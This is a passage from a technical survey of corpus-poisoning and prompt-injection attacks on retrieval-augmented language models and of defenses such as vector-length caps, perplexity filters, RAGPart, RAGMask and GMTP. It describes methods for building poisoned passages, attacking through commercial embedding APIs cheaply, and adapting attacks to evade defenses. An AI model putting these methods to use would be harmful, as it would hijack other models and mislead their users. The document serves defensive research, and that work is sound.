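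In the most targeted case, the attacker knows the exact query and needs each passage to work only for that query. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested this case on 11 BEIR corpora, using the benchmark's own natural questions as queries. The attacker plants one text per query. Most of the text is fixed and contains an instruction meant to hijack the language model. A program adds a short prefix, chosen by repeated trial to bring the whole text's vector close to the query's. Earlier studies of such hidden instructions often guaranteed retrieval, for example by having the user ask for the "latest email" when that email was the planted one.

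Chang and colleagues sampled 100 queries per corpus and counted an attack as successful when the planted text reached the top five results. The retriever was gte-modernbert-base, a small open model.

| Corpora | Prefix | Planted text in top five |
|---|---|---:|
| NFCorpus, NQ, SciFact, HotpotQA, DBPedia, SciDocs, FEVER | 5–10 tokens | Nearly 100% |
| MS MARCO, ArguAna | About 15 tokens | Typically above 80% |
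| All eleven | None | 0% |

The study's summary of "near-100% retrieval" on all 11 datasets overstates the results on MS MARCO and ArguAna. The failures fit the idea that planted text has to outscore the best clean passages. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best clean passage had an average cosine similarity to the query of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed.

An attack's success depends heavily on how many queries each poisoned passage must serve. With 50 universal passages on NQ, each passage's embedding has to be close to those of about 2,650 training queries on average. In the 2026 study by Li and colleagues, 50 such passages reached the top 20 for only 5.2% of test queries against the retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Chang and colleagues used one passage per query against the same model, and it reached the top five for every FiQA query they tested. The comparison is rough because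 the corpora and search methods differ, but a retriever's low attack success rate with universal passages is weak evidence that it resists an attacker targeting a single query.

Knowing the exact query is also a strong assumption, although small errors did not weaken the attack much. When Chang and colleagues paraphrased the queries after building the poison, its retrieval rate fell by less than 10% on most datasets. They also tested assistants that search a user's email and often reword the request first. In one test, text that repeated the user's question reached the top five only 56% of the time, while text with the optimized prefix always did.

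Knowledge of the corpus can also matter. In his preliminary case study on the security vendor's documents, Thornton found that poison reused unchanged from another corpus never succeeded, unlike poison adapted to those documents. Universal passages for Contriever transfer between corpora much more easily, so knowing the corpus seems to matter more for some attacks than for others.

### Building poison without the weights

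Researchers use "black-box" for several kinds of attacker. The weakest builds passages against one retriever and plants them in a system that uses another, which is called direct transfer. This almost never works with universal passages. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% between similar models, such as Contriever and Contriever-ms, and no success between different families. In 2025 tests of seven retrievers, most pairs had a success rate of 0.0%. In 2026, Li and colleagues tested every pairing of eight retrievers on three datasets with 50 passages and found only rates below 1%. Even Contriever-ms, the easiest target when the attacker has its weights, almost never returned passages built for another model.

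These results do not rule out an attack through a trained surrogate. The attacker would observe how the target ranks passages, train a model to imitate it, and run HotFlip on the imitation, since he has its weights. Direct transfer instead uses a model that was never fitted to the target. Li and colleagues (2026) left surrogates out because training good ones for large retrievers is expensive, and because a failed attack through a poor imitation would reveal little about the target. They name surrogate attacks as an open threat that could come close to the white-box rates.

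Direct transfer works far better when each passage targets one known query. On FiQA, Chang and colleagues built prefixes against each of eight embedding models and tested them on all the others. Success averaged 61% over the 56 pairs, ranging from 0% for text built on Contriever-ms and tested on OpenAI's model to 100% for several pairs, many of them within the Qwen family. One possible reason is that a prefix built for one question contains words related to its subject, which any competent retriever will recognize, while universal passages rely on quirks of a single model. FiQA is also much smaller than the corpora used to test universal passages.

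The individual figures are imprecise. All 64 rates in the comparison are multiples of 10%, which suggests ten queries per pair. If so, the 95% confidence interval extends up to 28% for a measured rate of 0% and down to 72% for a measured rate of 100%. *CamoDocs* (2026), which presents another poisoning attack, uses 1,000 queries per dataset because the usual 100 proved too few for a reliable evaluation.

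In Chang and colleagues' main attack, the attacker can send text to the target's embedding model and get vectors back, so the attack needs neither the model's weights nor a surrogate. Anyone with an account can do this with a commercial model. The search takes at most 150,000 requests per query and costs about $0.21 with OpenAI's or Voyage's models. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives a system's owner little protection if attackers can find out, or guess, which service the system uses.

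### Wording and computing time

HotFlip can place any token at any position, and its passages read as gibberish. The attack's success rate drops if part of the text has to carry a message, as when Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a fixed slogan. The rate also depends on how many tokens the attacker can choose. For Contriever-ms on NQ with 50 passages, it was 63.5% with 10 tokens, 81.6% with 20 and 79.2% with 100, so extra length stops helping early. For ColBERT, however, the rate rose from 11.5% to 20.1% when the passages grew from 50 tokens to 250.

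The tokens do not have to be next to each other. Chang and colleagues took already optimized prefixes and scattered their tokens at random through the rest of the text. Retrieval on FiQA stayed at 80% or more for five of the eight models, but fell to 22% for Contriever-ms and 6% for OpenAI's model. They expect that an attacker could recover much of the loss by optimizing the tokens in their scattered positions.

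More computing time also helps the attacker. The reproduction study ran HotFlip on Contriever-ms for up to 20,000 steps, four times the usual number, and success generally kept rising, especially with a single passage. A better search can also raise success without more steps. Su and colleagues compared three ways of choosing replacement tokens, each with 150 candidates per step. One picks them at random, HotFlip uses gradients at one random position, and their own AGGD uses gradients at all positions. The table gives ASR@20 with one passage on their 10,000-passage samples.

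| Search method | Contriever, NQ | ANCE, NQ | Contriever, MS MARCO | ANCE, MS MARCO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 80.2% | 31.0% | 66.9% | 49.4% |
| HotFlip | 91.1% | 65.7% | 83.7% | 76.2% |
| AGGD | 92.5% | 80.9% | 85.5% | 93.6% |

Weak and strong attacks are easy to tell apart on ANCE but barely distinguishable on Contriever, which is so easy to attack that even random candidates reach 80% of NQ queries. On MS MARCO, the choice of attack also changes which retriever looks safer. ANCE looks safer than Contriever by 7.5 points under HotFlip, but more vulnerable by 8.1 points under AGGD, the better search. The HotFlip difference is small compared with the variation between runs, while the AGGD difference is fairly clear.

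### Knowledge of the defense

Most of these experiments attack an undefended retriever. To test a defense, researchers can reuse that poison unchanged, which is a fixed attack, or rebuild it against the defended system, which is an adaptive one. Let *A* be all the poison that an attacker could build within a given budget, and ASR(*a*, *D*) the rate at which poison *a* gets past defense *D*. For any fixed attack *a*₀ in *A*,

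ASR(*a*₀, *D*) ≤ max over *a* in *A* of ASR(*a*, *D*)

The success rate measured with a fixed attack is at most the worst-case rate. If robustness means the share of queries that stay free of poison whatever the attacker does within the budget, the share measured under a fixed attack is an upper bound on robustness, and this bound can be very loose.

The transfer results show how changing the model can look like a defense. Suppose the owner of a system using Contriever fine-tunes it on MS MARCO, which produces Contriever-ms. Fifty passages built for Contriever reached 99.4% of NQ queries on that model, but passages carried over to Contriever-ms reach fewer than 0.5%. Fifty passages built against Contriever-ms itself reach 80.9% by Zhong and colleagues' figures and about 95% by the later ones, so nearly all the apparent protection comes from the attacker's passages having been built for the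 old model.

A cap on vector length raises a similar doubt. Zhong and colleagues report that capping Contriever's passage vectors at 1.75 lowered the attack's success rate from 99.4% to 0.6%, but they don't describe rebuilding the passages for the capped system. The original passages relied on having long vectors. An attacker who knew of the cap would concentrate on the angle between the vectors, as attackers of cosine-based retrievers already must. This is harder but can still work. BGE-M3, which scores by cosine, returned universal poison built against it for 21.2% of NQ queries in the 2026 study, and Chang and colleagues' attack on single queries used cosine similarity throughout.

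Chang and colleagues tested three defenses and adapted their attack to two of them. Rewording the user's query before the search made retrieval of the planted text slightly less frequent. When they optimized the prefix for several paraphrases at once, the attack worked as well as it had without the defense, and better on some datasets. The second defense, a perplexity filter, rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. The planted text was at first easy to distinguish this way, but repeating it lowered its perplexity below that of clean documents, and the retriever still returned it. A filter that also checked for repetition would probably catch this version, and the attacker would have to adapt again. The third defense, masking random tokens, had almost no effect even on the original attack, because a few surviving prefix tokens were enough for the text to be retrieved.

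Changing the attack can also reverse the ranking of two defenses, as it did for the two retrievers. A cap on vector length and a perplexity filter should both do well against ordinary HotFlip passages on Contriever, which have long embedding vectors and improbable wording. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-2 could separate such passages from real ones almost perfectly. The other two rows of the table are inferred from how the defenses work, not measured.

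| Poison | Length cap | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish with a long vector | Stops most | Stops most |
| Fluent text with a long vector | Stops most | Misses most |
| Gibberish for one query, vector of normal length | Misses most | Stops most |

A paper would rank the cap first if it tested only fluent universal poison, and the filter first if it tested only gibberish aimed at single queries. Each ranking would be correct for the attack tested, but the owner could not tell from either one which defense holds up against an attacker who can choose the type of poison.

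Adaptive tests also find only the best attack that the researchers managed to build, so a low success rate may reflect a poor search. HotFlip's results on ANCE would have looked like the worst case until AGGD improved on them. Results are also harder to compare when each defense faces a different attack, built with different skill and effort. A fixed attack is easy to run and repeat, and it measures protection against people who reuse published poison. A defense paper can report both success rates, along with the number of steps or requests the adaptive attack used, so that later researchers can tell whether they have searched harder.

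## Whether robustness must cost retrieval quality

When a defense blocks an attack but lowers accuracy on the clean corpus, the loss may come from a poorly chosen setting, a method that a better one could replace, or a real conflict between robustness and retrieval quality. Distinguishing these causes requires results at several settings of the same defense and an argument about what any defense could achieve.

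### Trade-off curves and dominance

Most defenses have a setting that makes them stronger or weaker, such as a filter's threshold or a cap on vector length. Let Q(s) be the clean retrieval quality at setting *s*, and A(s) the poison retrieval rate under a given attack. The trade-off curve is the set of points

(A(s), Q(s)) for all settings s

The curve runs from the undefended system to the defense's strongest setting, and the operating point is the point on the curve for the setting the owner uses.

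Papers often report results only without the defense and with it at one setting. If a weaker setting would have stopped nearly as much poison with half the loss in retrieval quality, these results make the defense look more harmful to retrieval than it needs to be. A comparison of two retrievers also gives two points, but no setting turns one retriever into the other. They differ in size, training data and often scoring rule, so the more robust one may have lower retrieval quality for reasons unrelated to its robustness.

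One defense dominates another if its clean quality is at least as high, its poison rate is at least as low, and it is strictly better on at least one of the two. On these two measures alone, there is no reason to run the dominated defense. If one defense has higher quality and the other has a lower poison rate, neither dominates, and the choice depends on how much harm a poisoned result does. The trade-off curves of two defenses can also cross, so that one defense is better for an owner who wants light protection and the other for an owner who wants heavy protection.

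A useful baseline is a system that refuses to answer a random share of queries. Refusing 40% of them lowers both the clean success rate and the poison rate by 40%. A defense that reduces both rates by the same proportion therefore does no better than random refusal, however much it lowers the poison rate.

### A cap on vector length

Zhong and colleagues published one of the few curves for a defense against universal poisoning. They capped the length of Contriever's passage vectors at a value α and tested five levels of the cap on Natural Questions (NQ), with 50 poisoned passages in the corpus for the attack runs. The capped vector should be

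E_clip(p) = E(p) × min(‖E(p)‖, α) / ‖E(p)‖

The formula printed in the paper has the ratio upside down. With a cap of 1.75, it would stretch a vector of length 3.5 to length 7, whereas the correct form shrinks it to 1.75. The experiments presumably used the correct form, since stretching long vectors would have helped the attacker.

| Cap α | Top-20 accuracy, no attack | Loss in points | Relative loss | ASR@20 |
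|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 56.7% | – | – | 99.4% |
| 2.25 | 52.4% | 4.3 | 7.6% | 7.2% |
| 2.00 | 52.6% | 4.1 | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| 1.75 | 53.4% | 3.3 | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| 1.50 | 52.2% | 4.5 | 7.9% | 0.2% |
| Towards 0 (cosine) | 49.8% | 6.9 | 12.2% | 0.0% |

At a cap of 1.75, accuracy falls by 3.3 points, or 5.8% of its starting value, which Zhong and colleagues round to 6%. The attack's success rate falls from 99.4% to 0.6%, which they report as a 99.4% relative reduction. This figure matches the undefended success rate only by coincidence. Random refusal would have to reduce accuracy to 0.3% to lower the success rate as far.

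A cap of 1.75 has higher accuracy and a lower poison rate than caps of 2.00 and 2.25. The remaining settings are all defensible. For example, tightening the cap from 1.75 to 1.50 loses the relevant passage for a net 41 of the 3,452 test queries and keeps poison out of the top 20 for 14 more queries. This is worthwhile only if a poisoned result is about three times as bad as a missing one, and only during an attack.

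Accuracy rises from 52.4% to 53.4% as the cap tightens from 2.25 to 1.75 and then falls again, but the rise may be noise. With 3,452 queries, each accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 points, and the difference between two of them has a margin of about 2.4 points if they are treated as separate samples. A paired comparison would be more precise because the runs share their queries. In that comparison, a one-point rise would be statistically significant if fewer than about 9% of queries changed between found and not found, but the published averages don't include that share. The 3.3-point loss exceeds even the 2.4-point margin, so the cap very likely lowers accuracy. The evidence for choosing 1.75 over neighboring values is weaker.

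Capping vector length can lower a passage's score but cannot raise it, as long as the score is positive. A relevant passage can therefore be overtaken only if its own vector was longer than the cap. The net loss of 4.3 points at the loosest cap, 2.25, means that at least 148 queries had relevant passages with vectors longer than that. Contriever apparently gives some useful passages longer vectors, and capping removes this information along with the attacker's advantage. A retriever trained with cosine similarity from the start stores no information in vector length, so it would not have this loss. Part of the loss may therefore come from changing the scoring rule after training.

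The accuracy column would stay the same under any attack, because it involves no poison. The success rates are only lower bounds, because Zhong and colleagues describe no attack rebuilt for the capped retriever. A capped passage scores at most

α ‖**q**‖ cos θ

so length beyond α gains the attacker nothing, but length up to α still helps. If ordinary passages on NQ have the same average vector length as those on ArguAna (1.69), a cap of 2.25 leaves the attacker a 33% advantage in score over an average passage at the same angle, and a cap of 1.75 leaves 4%. A rebuilt attack would then recover more ground against the loose caps than against the tight ones, which would change the shape of the curve as well as its position. Zhong and colleagues themselves warn that vector length may be a weaker signal when an attacker targets a narrower set of queries or a retriever such as ColBERT.

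They give no curve for their other defense, the perplexity filter. Varying its threshold would produce one, and the curve should stay close to full accuracy for this kind of poison because GPT-2's scores for real and poisoned passages barely overlap.

### The argument that a cost is unavoidable

The capped retriever loses accuracy, but that does not show that every defense must. A more general argument comes from *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which studies the kind of model used as a re-ranker. It analyzes an attacker who tries to move an existing document up the list by replacing up to a share ε of its words with synonyms. If ε is 0.1, the attacker may change up to five words of a 50-word document. The analysis can be set out as an argument with four premises.

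1. The error under attack is the sum of the error on clean documents and an error due to fragility.
2. Ordinary training reduces the error on clean documents and can leave the fragility untouched.
3. Reducing the fragility means keeping the ranking the same when someone edits the documents.
4. Keeping the ranking the same in this way makes it less accurate on clean documents.

The split into two errors is a matter of definition:

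R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

R_nat, the natural ranking error, is the share of documents that the model puts at the wrong rank. R_bdy, the boundary ranking error, is the share that it ranks correctly but that a permitted edit could push across a decision boundary, to a higher rank than is correct. If a model misplaces 30 documents in 100 and an attacker could lift 40 of the other 70, the robust error is 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70. The equation is compatible with a trade-off and with none, because a better model could cut the 40 to 10 while still misplacing only 30, but the 30 could also grow to 45 as the 40 shrinks.

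The definition of boundary error can even create the appearance of a trade-off. Only correctly ranked documents count towards the boundary error, so it cannot exceed 1 − R_nat. A model that ranks every document wrongly has a boundary error of zero, so a low boundary error alone does not show that a model is good.

Liu and colleagues (2023) support the empirical premise about ordinary training with earlier experiments in which effective ranking models were highly vulnerable to synonym attacks. The link between fragility and a stable ranking comes from a theorem that the boundary error is at most the share of documents whose rank some permitted edit can change. This holds because an edit that lifts a correctly ranked document also changes its rank. Making the ranking stable is therefore enough to reduce the boundary error.

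The conclusion depends on the last premise, that stability reduces accuracy, which has the least support. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Tsipras and colleagues for the claim that the two goals "may be at odds", which makes a conflict possible. It would be unavoidable only if a permitted edit could change which documents are relevant. For example, a thesaurus might offer "good" for "positive", but a positive test result can be the opposite of a good one. A model that treated the two texts alike would be stable but would rank some medical documents wrongly. If every permitted edit preserved meaning, both errors would be zero for a model that ranked purely by meaning.

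Liu and colleagues use the analysis to design a training method rather than to show that a cost is inevitable. The method minimizes

L = λ L_nat + (1 − λ) L_adv

where L_nat penalizes wrong rankings on labelled data and L_adv penalizes any difference between the model's rankings before and after an attack. Varying λ traces a trade-off curve, with a separate training run for each point. L_adv needs no relevance labels, so training can also draw on unlabelled documents. On MS MARCO, Liu and colleagues report better defense than data augmentation or ordinary adversarial training gave, with effectiveness maintained. If that holds, some of the loss from the older methods came from the methods and could be avoided.

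The argument applies only in part to corpus poisoning, because it assumes an attacker who edits documents already in the collection rather than inserting new ones. It concerns whether a small edit to a real document can change that document's rank. Robustness to inserted passages depends instead on whether the attacker can write *any* text that outscores the *k*-th best clean passage. A universal HotFlip passage is a string of unrelated words, far from any real document. In principle, a retriever could give such strings low scores without changing the score of any real passage, which would leave its clean quality unchanged. In practice, one network computes all the vectors, so training it on gibberish may shift the vectors of ordinary text. The theory does not predict the size of this shift, so it has to be measured.

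Retrieval papers also do not report its kind of error. This error counts a document as wrong whether it slips from rank 1 to rank 2 or from rank 500 to rank 501, while nDCG@10 weights the two very differently. Even with a proof that this error must rise, an owner would not know how many points of nDCG they would lose.

### Retrievers that do better on both measures

If robustness always reduced retrieval quality, the retrievers that are hardest to poison should tend to be worse at ordinary search. Li and colleagues (2026) measured robustness and quality on the same collections. The table gives clean nDCG@10 and the success rate of 50 universal passages built with full access to each model. Contriever here is the version fine-tuned on MS MARCO, and published attack success rates for it disagree.

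| Retriever | HotpotQA, nDCG@10 | HotpotQA, ASR@20 | NQ, nDCG@10 | NQ, ASR@20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Contriever | 0.638 | 99.5% | 0.498 | 94.8% |
| BGE-M3 | 0.695 | 55.0% | 0.606 | 21.2% |
| Linq | 0.764 | 43.8% | 0.704 | 14.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 0.444 | 24.1% | 0.607 | 11.9% |
| DIVER | 0.658 | 13.5% | 0.542 | 20.7% |
| Qwen3 | 0.768 | 11.0% | 0.649 | 5.2% |
| ReasonIR | 0.628 | 0.7% | 0.526 | 3.8% |
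| GTE | 0.730 | 0.0% | 0.668 | 0.0% |

Contriever and BGE-M3 are small encoder models with 110 and 561 million parameters, while Qwen3, GTE and ReasonIR are built on large language models with 4 to 8 billion. On HotpotQA, BGE-M3 has a higher nDCG@10 than Contriever and a lower poison rate, which is the share of queries for which a retriever returns poison. Qwen3 improves on BGE-M3 in both measures. GTE also does better than Contriever and BGE-M3 on both, with an nDCG@10 14% above Contriever's. ReasonIR and Contriever differ by only 0.010 in nDCG@10, but ReasonIR returns poison for 0.7% of queries and Contriever for 99.5%.

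Retrieval quality and robustness trade off only among the best models. On HotpotQA, Qwen3 has a slightly higher nDCG@10 than GTE (0.768 against 0.730) but also a higher poison rate. On NQ, GTE beats Qwen3 on both measures, but Linq has higher quality than GTE and a higher poison rate. On MS MARCO there is no trade-off, because GTE has both the highest nDCG@10 of the eight models (0.460) and the lowest poison rate.

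A trade-off across models would produce a positive correlation between retrieval quality and poison rate. The rank correlations are −0.14 on HotpotQA, −0.45 on NQ and −0.40 on MS MARCO. With only eight models, none of these is distinguishable from zero, so the data do not show that better retrievers are safer, but they do count against the idea that a robust retriever has to be a poor one.

These comparisons are still between different models, so they don't show how making GTE or Qwen3 more robust would affect its retrieval quality. Scale or better training data could have improved both robustness and retrieval quality, hiding a trade-off that appears when scale and data are held fixed. The Qwen3 family allows a narrower comparison, since its three sizes share a design. From 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the poisoning success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% to 11.0%, and the larger models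 are also better retrievers. On NQ, however, the model with 4 billion parameters was slightly harder to poison than the one with 8 billion.

Switching from Contriever to GTE takes more storage and computing power, which a plot of retrieval quality against poison rate doesn't show. Contriever's vectors have 768 numbers and GTE's have 3,584. For HotpotQA's 5.2 million passages, stored at four bytes per number, the index grows from about 16 to 75 gigabytes. GTE's network is also more than 60 times as large, so encoding each passage and query takes more computation.

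### What a success rate of zero can mean

The attack's success rate against GTE was 0.0% on all three collections, with either 10 or 50 poisoned passages, over five random seeds. A shortage of queries cannot explain this, because HotpotQA has 7,405 test queries, and if none of them returns a poisoned passage, the 95% interval for the rate ends at about 0.05%. But that interval covers only the passages that the attack produced. Either no text of that length can succeed against GTE, or such text exists and HotFlip did not find it.

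Results for other models suggest that a low attack success rate may reflect a limited search. Linq's rate on MS MARCO was 0.0% with ten passages, but on HotpotQA it was 15.6% with ten and 43.8% with 50. Running the attack longer can have an even larger effect. Pathmanathan and colleagues attacked the retriever Multilingual E5 on a small set of NQ queries with no defense in place. The attack succeeded 16% of the time after 30 rounds of HotFlip, 78% after 60, and 90% after 100. They had limited most of their experiments to 30 rounds to save time, and those results alone would have made the model look fairly robust. They note that GTE Large, an earlier and smaller model than the GTE in the table above, also needed more rounds than weaker retrievers.

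An attack success rate of zero can mislead, because a retriever that resists one attack may still fail against another. When Zhong and colleagues adapted their universal attack to BM25, the search produced passages that repeated a single word, such as "what" fifty times, and these never reached the top 20. But when Sung and colleagues made passages by copying each query, those passages reached BM25's top ten for every query on SciFact.

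Li and colleagues examined several possible sources of GTE's robustness, including the spread of the vectors, which they measured by the average cosine similarity between random pairs of passages. When this average is high, the vectors crowd into a narrow cone, where a single planted vector might lie close to many queries. On MS MARCO the average correlated strongly with the poison rate (*r* = 0.91, leaving out Contriever). To test whether the link is causal, they fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3 model with a penalty on crowded vectors. On FiQA this reduced the average similarity from 0.801 to 0.139 without lowering retrieval quality (nDCG@10 stayed at 0.355). It did not consistently improve robustness, though they tested this only against misspelled and reworded queries.

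Their second experiment tested the role of attention. In most models built on large language models, each word's representation depends only on the words before it, but GTE also uses the words after it. Li and colleagues modified the small Qwen3 model to do the same and again found no consistent improvement, though they caution that their fine-tuning may have been too brief for the change to take effect. GTE's developers have not published its training details, and Li and colleagues leave the cause open.

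Both experiments test why GTE is robust, assuming that it is. Neither includes a longer or stronger white-box attack on GTE, so they don't show whether one would succeed. The best evidence that GTE is really robust is indirect. The same attack worked on Linq, a model of the same size, and GTE was also the steadiest of the eight models when users' queries contained typos or rewordings, a test that does not depend on any search for poison.

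One check would avoid the search for text altogether. Scale the vectors of *n* target queries to length 1, call them **u**₁ to **u**ₙ, and let **ū** be their average. For any passage vector **p** of length 1, the average cosine similarity to the queries is

**ū** · **p** ≤ ‖**ū**‖

The best possible vector points in the direction of **ū**. Researchers could insert this vector for each of the 50 query clusters directly into GTE's index and count how often it reaches the top 20. If it rarely did, the attack's strategy would be hopeless against GTE, whatever words were used. If it often did, GTE would be vulnerable, and a better search might find the words needed to exploit that.

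Even a favorable result would cover only universal attacks. An attacker who writes a passage for one known query might still succeed, as Chang and colleagues did against Qwen3.

### False passages that match the query

Gibberish differs from real text, and that leaves room for a defense that costs little. The room shrinks as poison comes to resemble the passages that users want. Suppose a defense decides what to remove by some set of measurements, such as similarity, wording and vector length. Let *t* be the share of poisoned passages it removes and *f* the share of relevant ones. Then for any rule based on those measurements,

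t − f ≤ D

where D is the total variation distance between the two kinds of passage: 1 if the measurements never overlap and 0 if they have the same distribution. When D is 1, a defense can remove all the poison and nothing else. When D is 0, removing nine in ten poisoned passages means removing nine in ten relevant ones, which is no better than refusing queries at random.

Pathmanathan and colleagues describe a case close to the second extreme. For the query "Where is Mount Everest located?", one passage says that the mountain lies between Nepal and Tibet and another says that it is in Spain. Both passages are on topic and answer the question in the form the user expects, so a retriever trained to find passages on the subject of a query is working as trained when it returns both. Pathmanathan and colleagues built their defenses, RAGPart and RAGMask, for a different situation, in which an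 attacker adds text to an irrelevant document so that it will be retrieved. A seller might do this to make a product appear in searches for something else. A defense can look for the added text because it is out of place in the document, but the passage about Spain has no added text.

They conclude that nothing can be done about such passages at the retrieval stage and that the language model that writes the answer should handle the defense. This is convincing as a claim about similarity scores but too strong as a claim about every retrieval-side defense, and their own appendix mentions an exception. Developers could train the encoder on hard negatives, here false passages paired with the questions they appear to answer, until it places the passage about Spain further from the query.

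That would store facts in the encoder and work only for facts that were settled at the time of training. Many systems use retrieval because facts change. An encoder that had learned who runs a company would rank the first true report of a successor too low, since that report looks just like a planted falsehood. The CorruptRAG attack exploits the same ambiguity by stating that the correct answer is out of date. The more an encoder's rankings depend on stored facts, the more true updates it will rank too low, and a benchmark with a fixed corpus and fixed labels would not measure this loss.

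A system can also use evidence from outside the passage. It could favor answers that several passages agree on, but an attacker who plants five passages may outnumber the true ones, since a typical NQ query has only one or two passages labelled as relevant. This rule would also penalize a correct passage that is the only one on its subject. Alternatively, the owner could accept text only from trusted sources, which blocks planted falsehoods without anyone having to recognize them, but also excludes every true passage that only an outsider would have written.

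## What published defenses report, and whether the figures can be compared

Researchers who propose a defense usually report that it stops most poisoning and does little harm to ordinary search. How each team tested determines whether a system's owner can use those reports to choose between defenses. The five papers below, from 2025 and 2026, are a sample of a larger literature.

### Finding the words that make a document match

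RAGPart, RAGMask and GMTP are all based on the assumption that a small part of a poisoned document causes its retrieval, so diluting, deleting or detecting that part should stop the attack.

RAGPart, by Pathmanathan and colleagues, splits every document into fragments, encodes each one separately and averages the resulting vectors in groups. Five fragments give ten possible groups of three, so the system builds ten indexes, searches them all and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. If the poison is in only one fragment, averaging that fragment's vector with two clean ones weakens the poison's effect.

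RAGMask hides a few tokens of a retrieved document at a time and deletes any stretch whose absence lowers the document's similarity to the query by at least a threshold δ. It then rescores and reranks the shortened documents.

The attacker picked three random irrelevant documents per query and altered them to make the retriever return them. Three of the attacks added text, which was either a block of HotFlip tokens, HotFlip tokens spread through the document, or a copy of the query. The fourth, AdvRAGgen, used a language model trained to paraphrase the document to match the query. The table averages the appendix results over four retrievers (Contriever, ANCE, Multilingual E5 and GTE Large). It also averages the poison results over the four attacks.

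| | NQ, clean success | NQ, poison retrieved | FiQA, clean success | FiQA, poison retrieved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No defense | 74.0% | 58.8% | 58.5% | 64.9% |
| RAGPart, single fragments | 43.0% | 2.9% | 31.8% | 5.0% |
| RAGPart, groups of three | 49.3% | 2.5% | 39.0% | 2.9% |
| RAGMask | 60.8% | 5.4% | 43.8% | 3.4% |

Both defenses stop nearly all of this poison. Pathmanathan and colleagues write that the defenses also preserve retrieval quality, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the table. RAGPart with groups of three loses a third of the clean successes on each collection, and RAGMask loses 18% of them on NQ and 25% on FiQA. With ANCE on NQ, RAGPart cuts clean success from 55% to 18%.

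Some of that loss comes from the chosen settings. Pathmanathan and colleagues also varied the settings on FiQA, using AdvRAGgen as the attack. They don't name the retriever, but the figures match those for Multilingual E5.

| Setting | Clean success | Poison retrieved |
|---|---:|---:|
| RAGPart, groups of three | 60% | 14% |
| RAGPart, all five fragments averaged | 60% | 7% |
| RAGMask, 10 tokens hidden, δ = 0.01 | 66% | 7% |
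| RAGMask, 25 tokens hidden, δ = 0.05 | 71% | 9% |
| RAGMask, 25 tokens hidden, δ = 0.1 | 74% | 22% |
| RAGMask, 25 tokens hidden, δ = 0.5 | 74% | 57% |

Averaging all five fragments leaves only one index, so there is nothing to vote on. This version lets through half as much poison as groups of three with the same clean success, which suggests that the averaging protects the system and the voting adds little. Pathmanathan and colleagues derive a sufficient condition for the vote to be safe. With two poisoned fragments out of five, groups of three meet this condition but groups of five don't. The better result for groups of five doesn't contradict the condition, because it isn't a necessary one, but the condition is a poor guide to the best group size.

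For RAGMask, the attack results in the main comparison match the setting with 10 hidden tokens and δ = 0.01. Many owners would prefer hiding 25 tokens with δ = 0.05, which would have kept five more points of clean success but let through two more points of poison. In the same test, clean success on FiQA is 67% with 1 token hidden and 66% with 10, so the mismatch in mask lengths noted earlier matters little for this retriever.

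The undefended scores are a bigger problem because they are inconsistent. At δ = 0.5, the poison rate is 57% for every mask length and clean success equals the undefended 74%, so RAGMask probably deletes nothing at that setting. If so, the undefended poison rate should also be 57%, but the paper reports 95%. The paper also reports two undefended clean success rates for what seems to be the same retriever, 74% in this test and 79% in the main one. RAGMask's clean loss is about 8 or 12 points, depending on which baseline is right.

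Pathmanathan and colleagues did not adapt any attack to their defenses. When they ran HotFlip for up to 100 rounds instead of 30, RAGPart let through at most 2% and RAGMask at most 6%, but the poison still targeted the undefended retriever. They argue that adapting to RAGPart is hard because one poisoned fragment would need an unusually long vector to dominate the average. This holds if the attacker controls only one fragment, but someone who writes the whole document could put query-like text in every fragment, so averaging would not dilute it.

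Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, look for words that are both influential and out of place. For each token *t* in a retrieved document, GMTP computes

g_t = ‖∇ Sim(q, d)‖

where the gradient is taken with respect to the token's own vector. A large g_t means that the token strongly affects the similarity between query *q* and document *d*. GMTP takes up to ten tokens with the largest values, hides each in turn and uses BERT, a small language model, to estimate how likely the hidden token was. It averages the five lowest probabilities and discards the document if the average is below a tenth of the typical value for relevant documents. In a sentence on boiling eggs, BERT can guess a hidden "water". It can hardly ever guess a HotFlip token.

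Kim and colleagues tested 200 queries per dataset and retrieved ten documents for each query. The table gives their results on NQ with the DPR retriever. In the AdvDecoding attack, a language model writes fairly fluent poisoned text designed to be retrieved when a query contains the word "iPhone".

| Attack and defense | Clean nDCG@10 | nDCG@10 under attack | Filtering rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
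| PoisonedRAG, no defense | 0.418 | 0.313 | – |
| PoisonedRAG, perplexity filter | 0.417 | 0.415 | 99.6% |
| PoisonedRAG, GMTP | 0.478 | 0.476 | 100% |
| AdvDecoding, no defense | 0.418 | 0.414 | – |
| AdvDecoding, perplexity filter | 0.417 | 0.414 | 54.8% |
| AdvDecoding, GMTP | 0.389 | 0.389 | 100% |

A defense's clean score should not depend on the attack, but GMTP's clean score on NQ is 0.478 in one block of results and 0.389 in the other. The undefended score is 0.418 in both, so GMTP improves clean retrieval by 14% in the first block and worsens it by 7% in the second. Different settings in the two blocks could explain this. On MS MARCO, GMTP worsens clean retrieval in both blocks, by 23% and 33%.

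A perplexity filter removes PoisonedRAG's HotFlip text almost as completely as GMTP does, and it lowers the clean score by only 0.001. GMTP's advantage is against fluent poisoned text, such as AdvDecoding's. Under that attack, nDCG is still lower with GMTP (0.389) than with no defense (0.414), because five AdvDecoding documents displace few relevant ones. However, GMTP reduced the share of answers that followed the attacker's instruction from 13.0% to 0.5%.

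### Reranking by stability or agreement

ProGRank and GRADA leave each passage's text alone and change its position in the results.

Yin and colleagues designed ProGRank to push down passages whose match with the query is unstable. For each query and passage, ProGRank disturbs the computation *R* times by dropping random tokens or internal units of the encoder. Each time it computes the gradient **g**ᵣ of the similarity score with respect to a few of the retriever's parameters. The agreement among these gradients is

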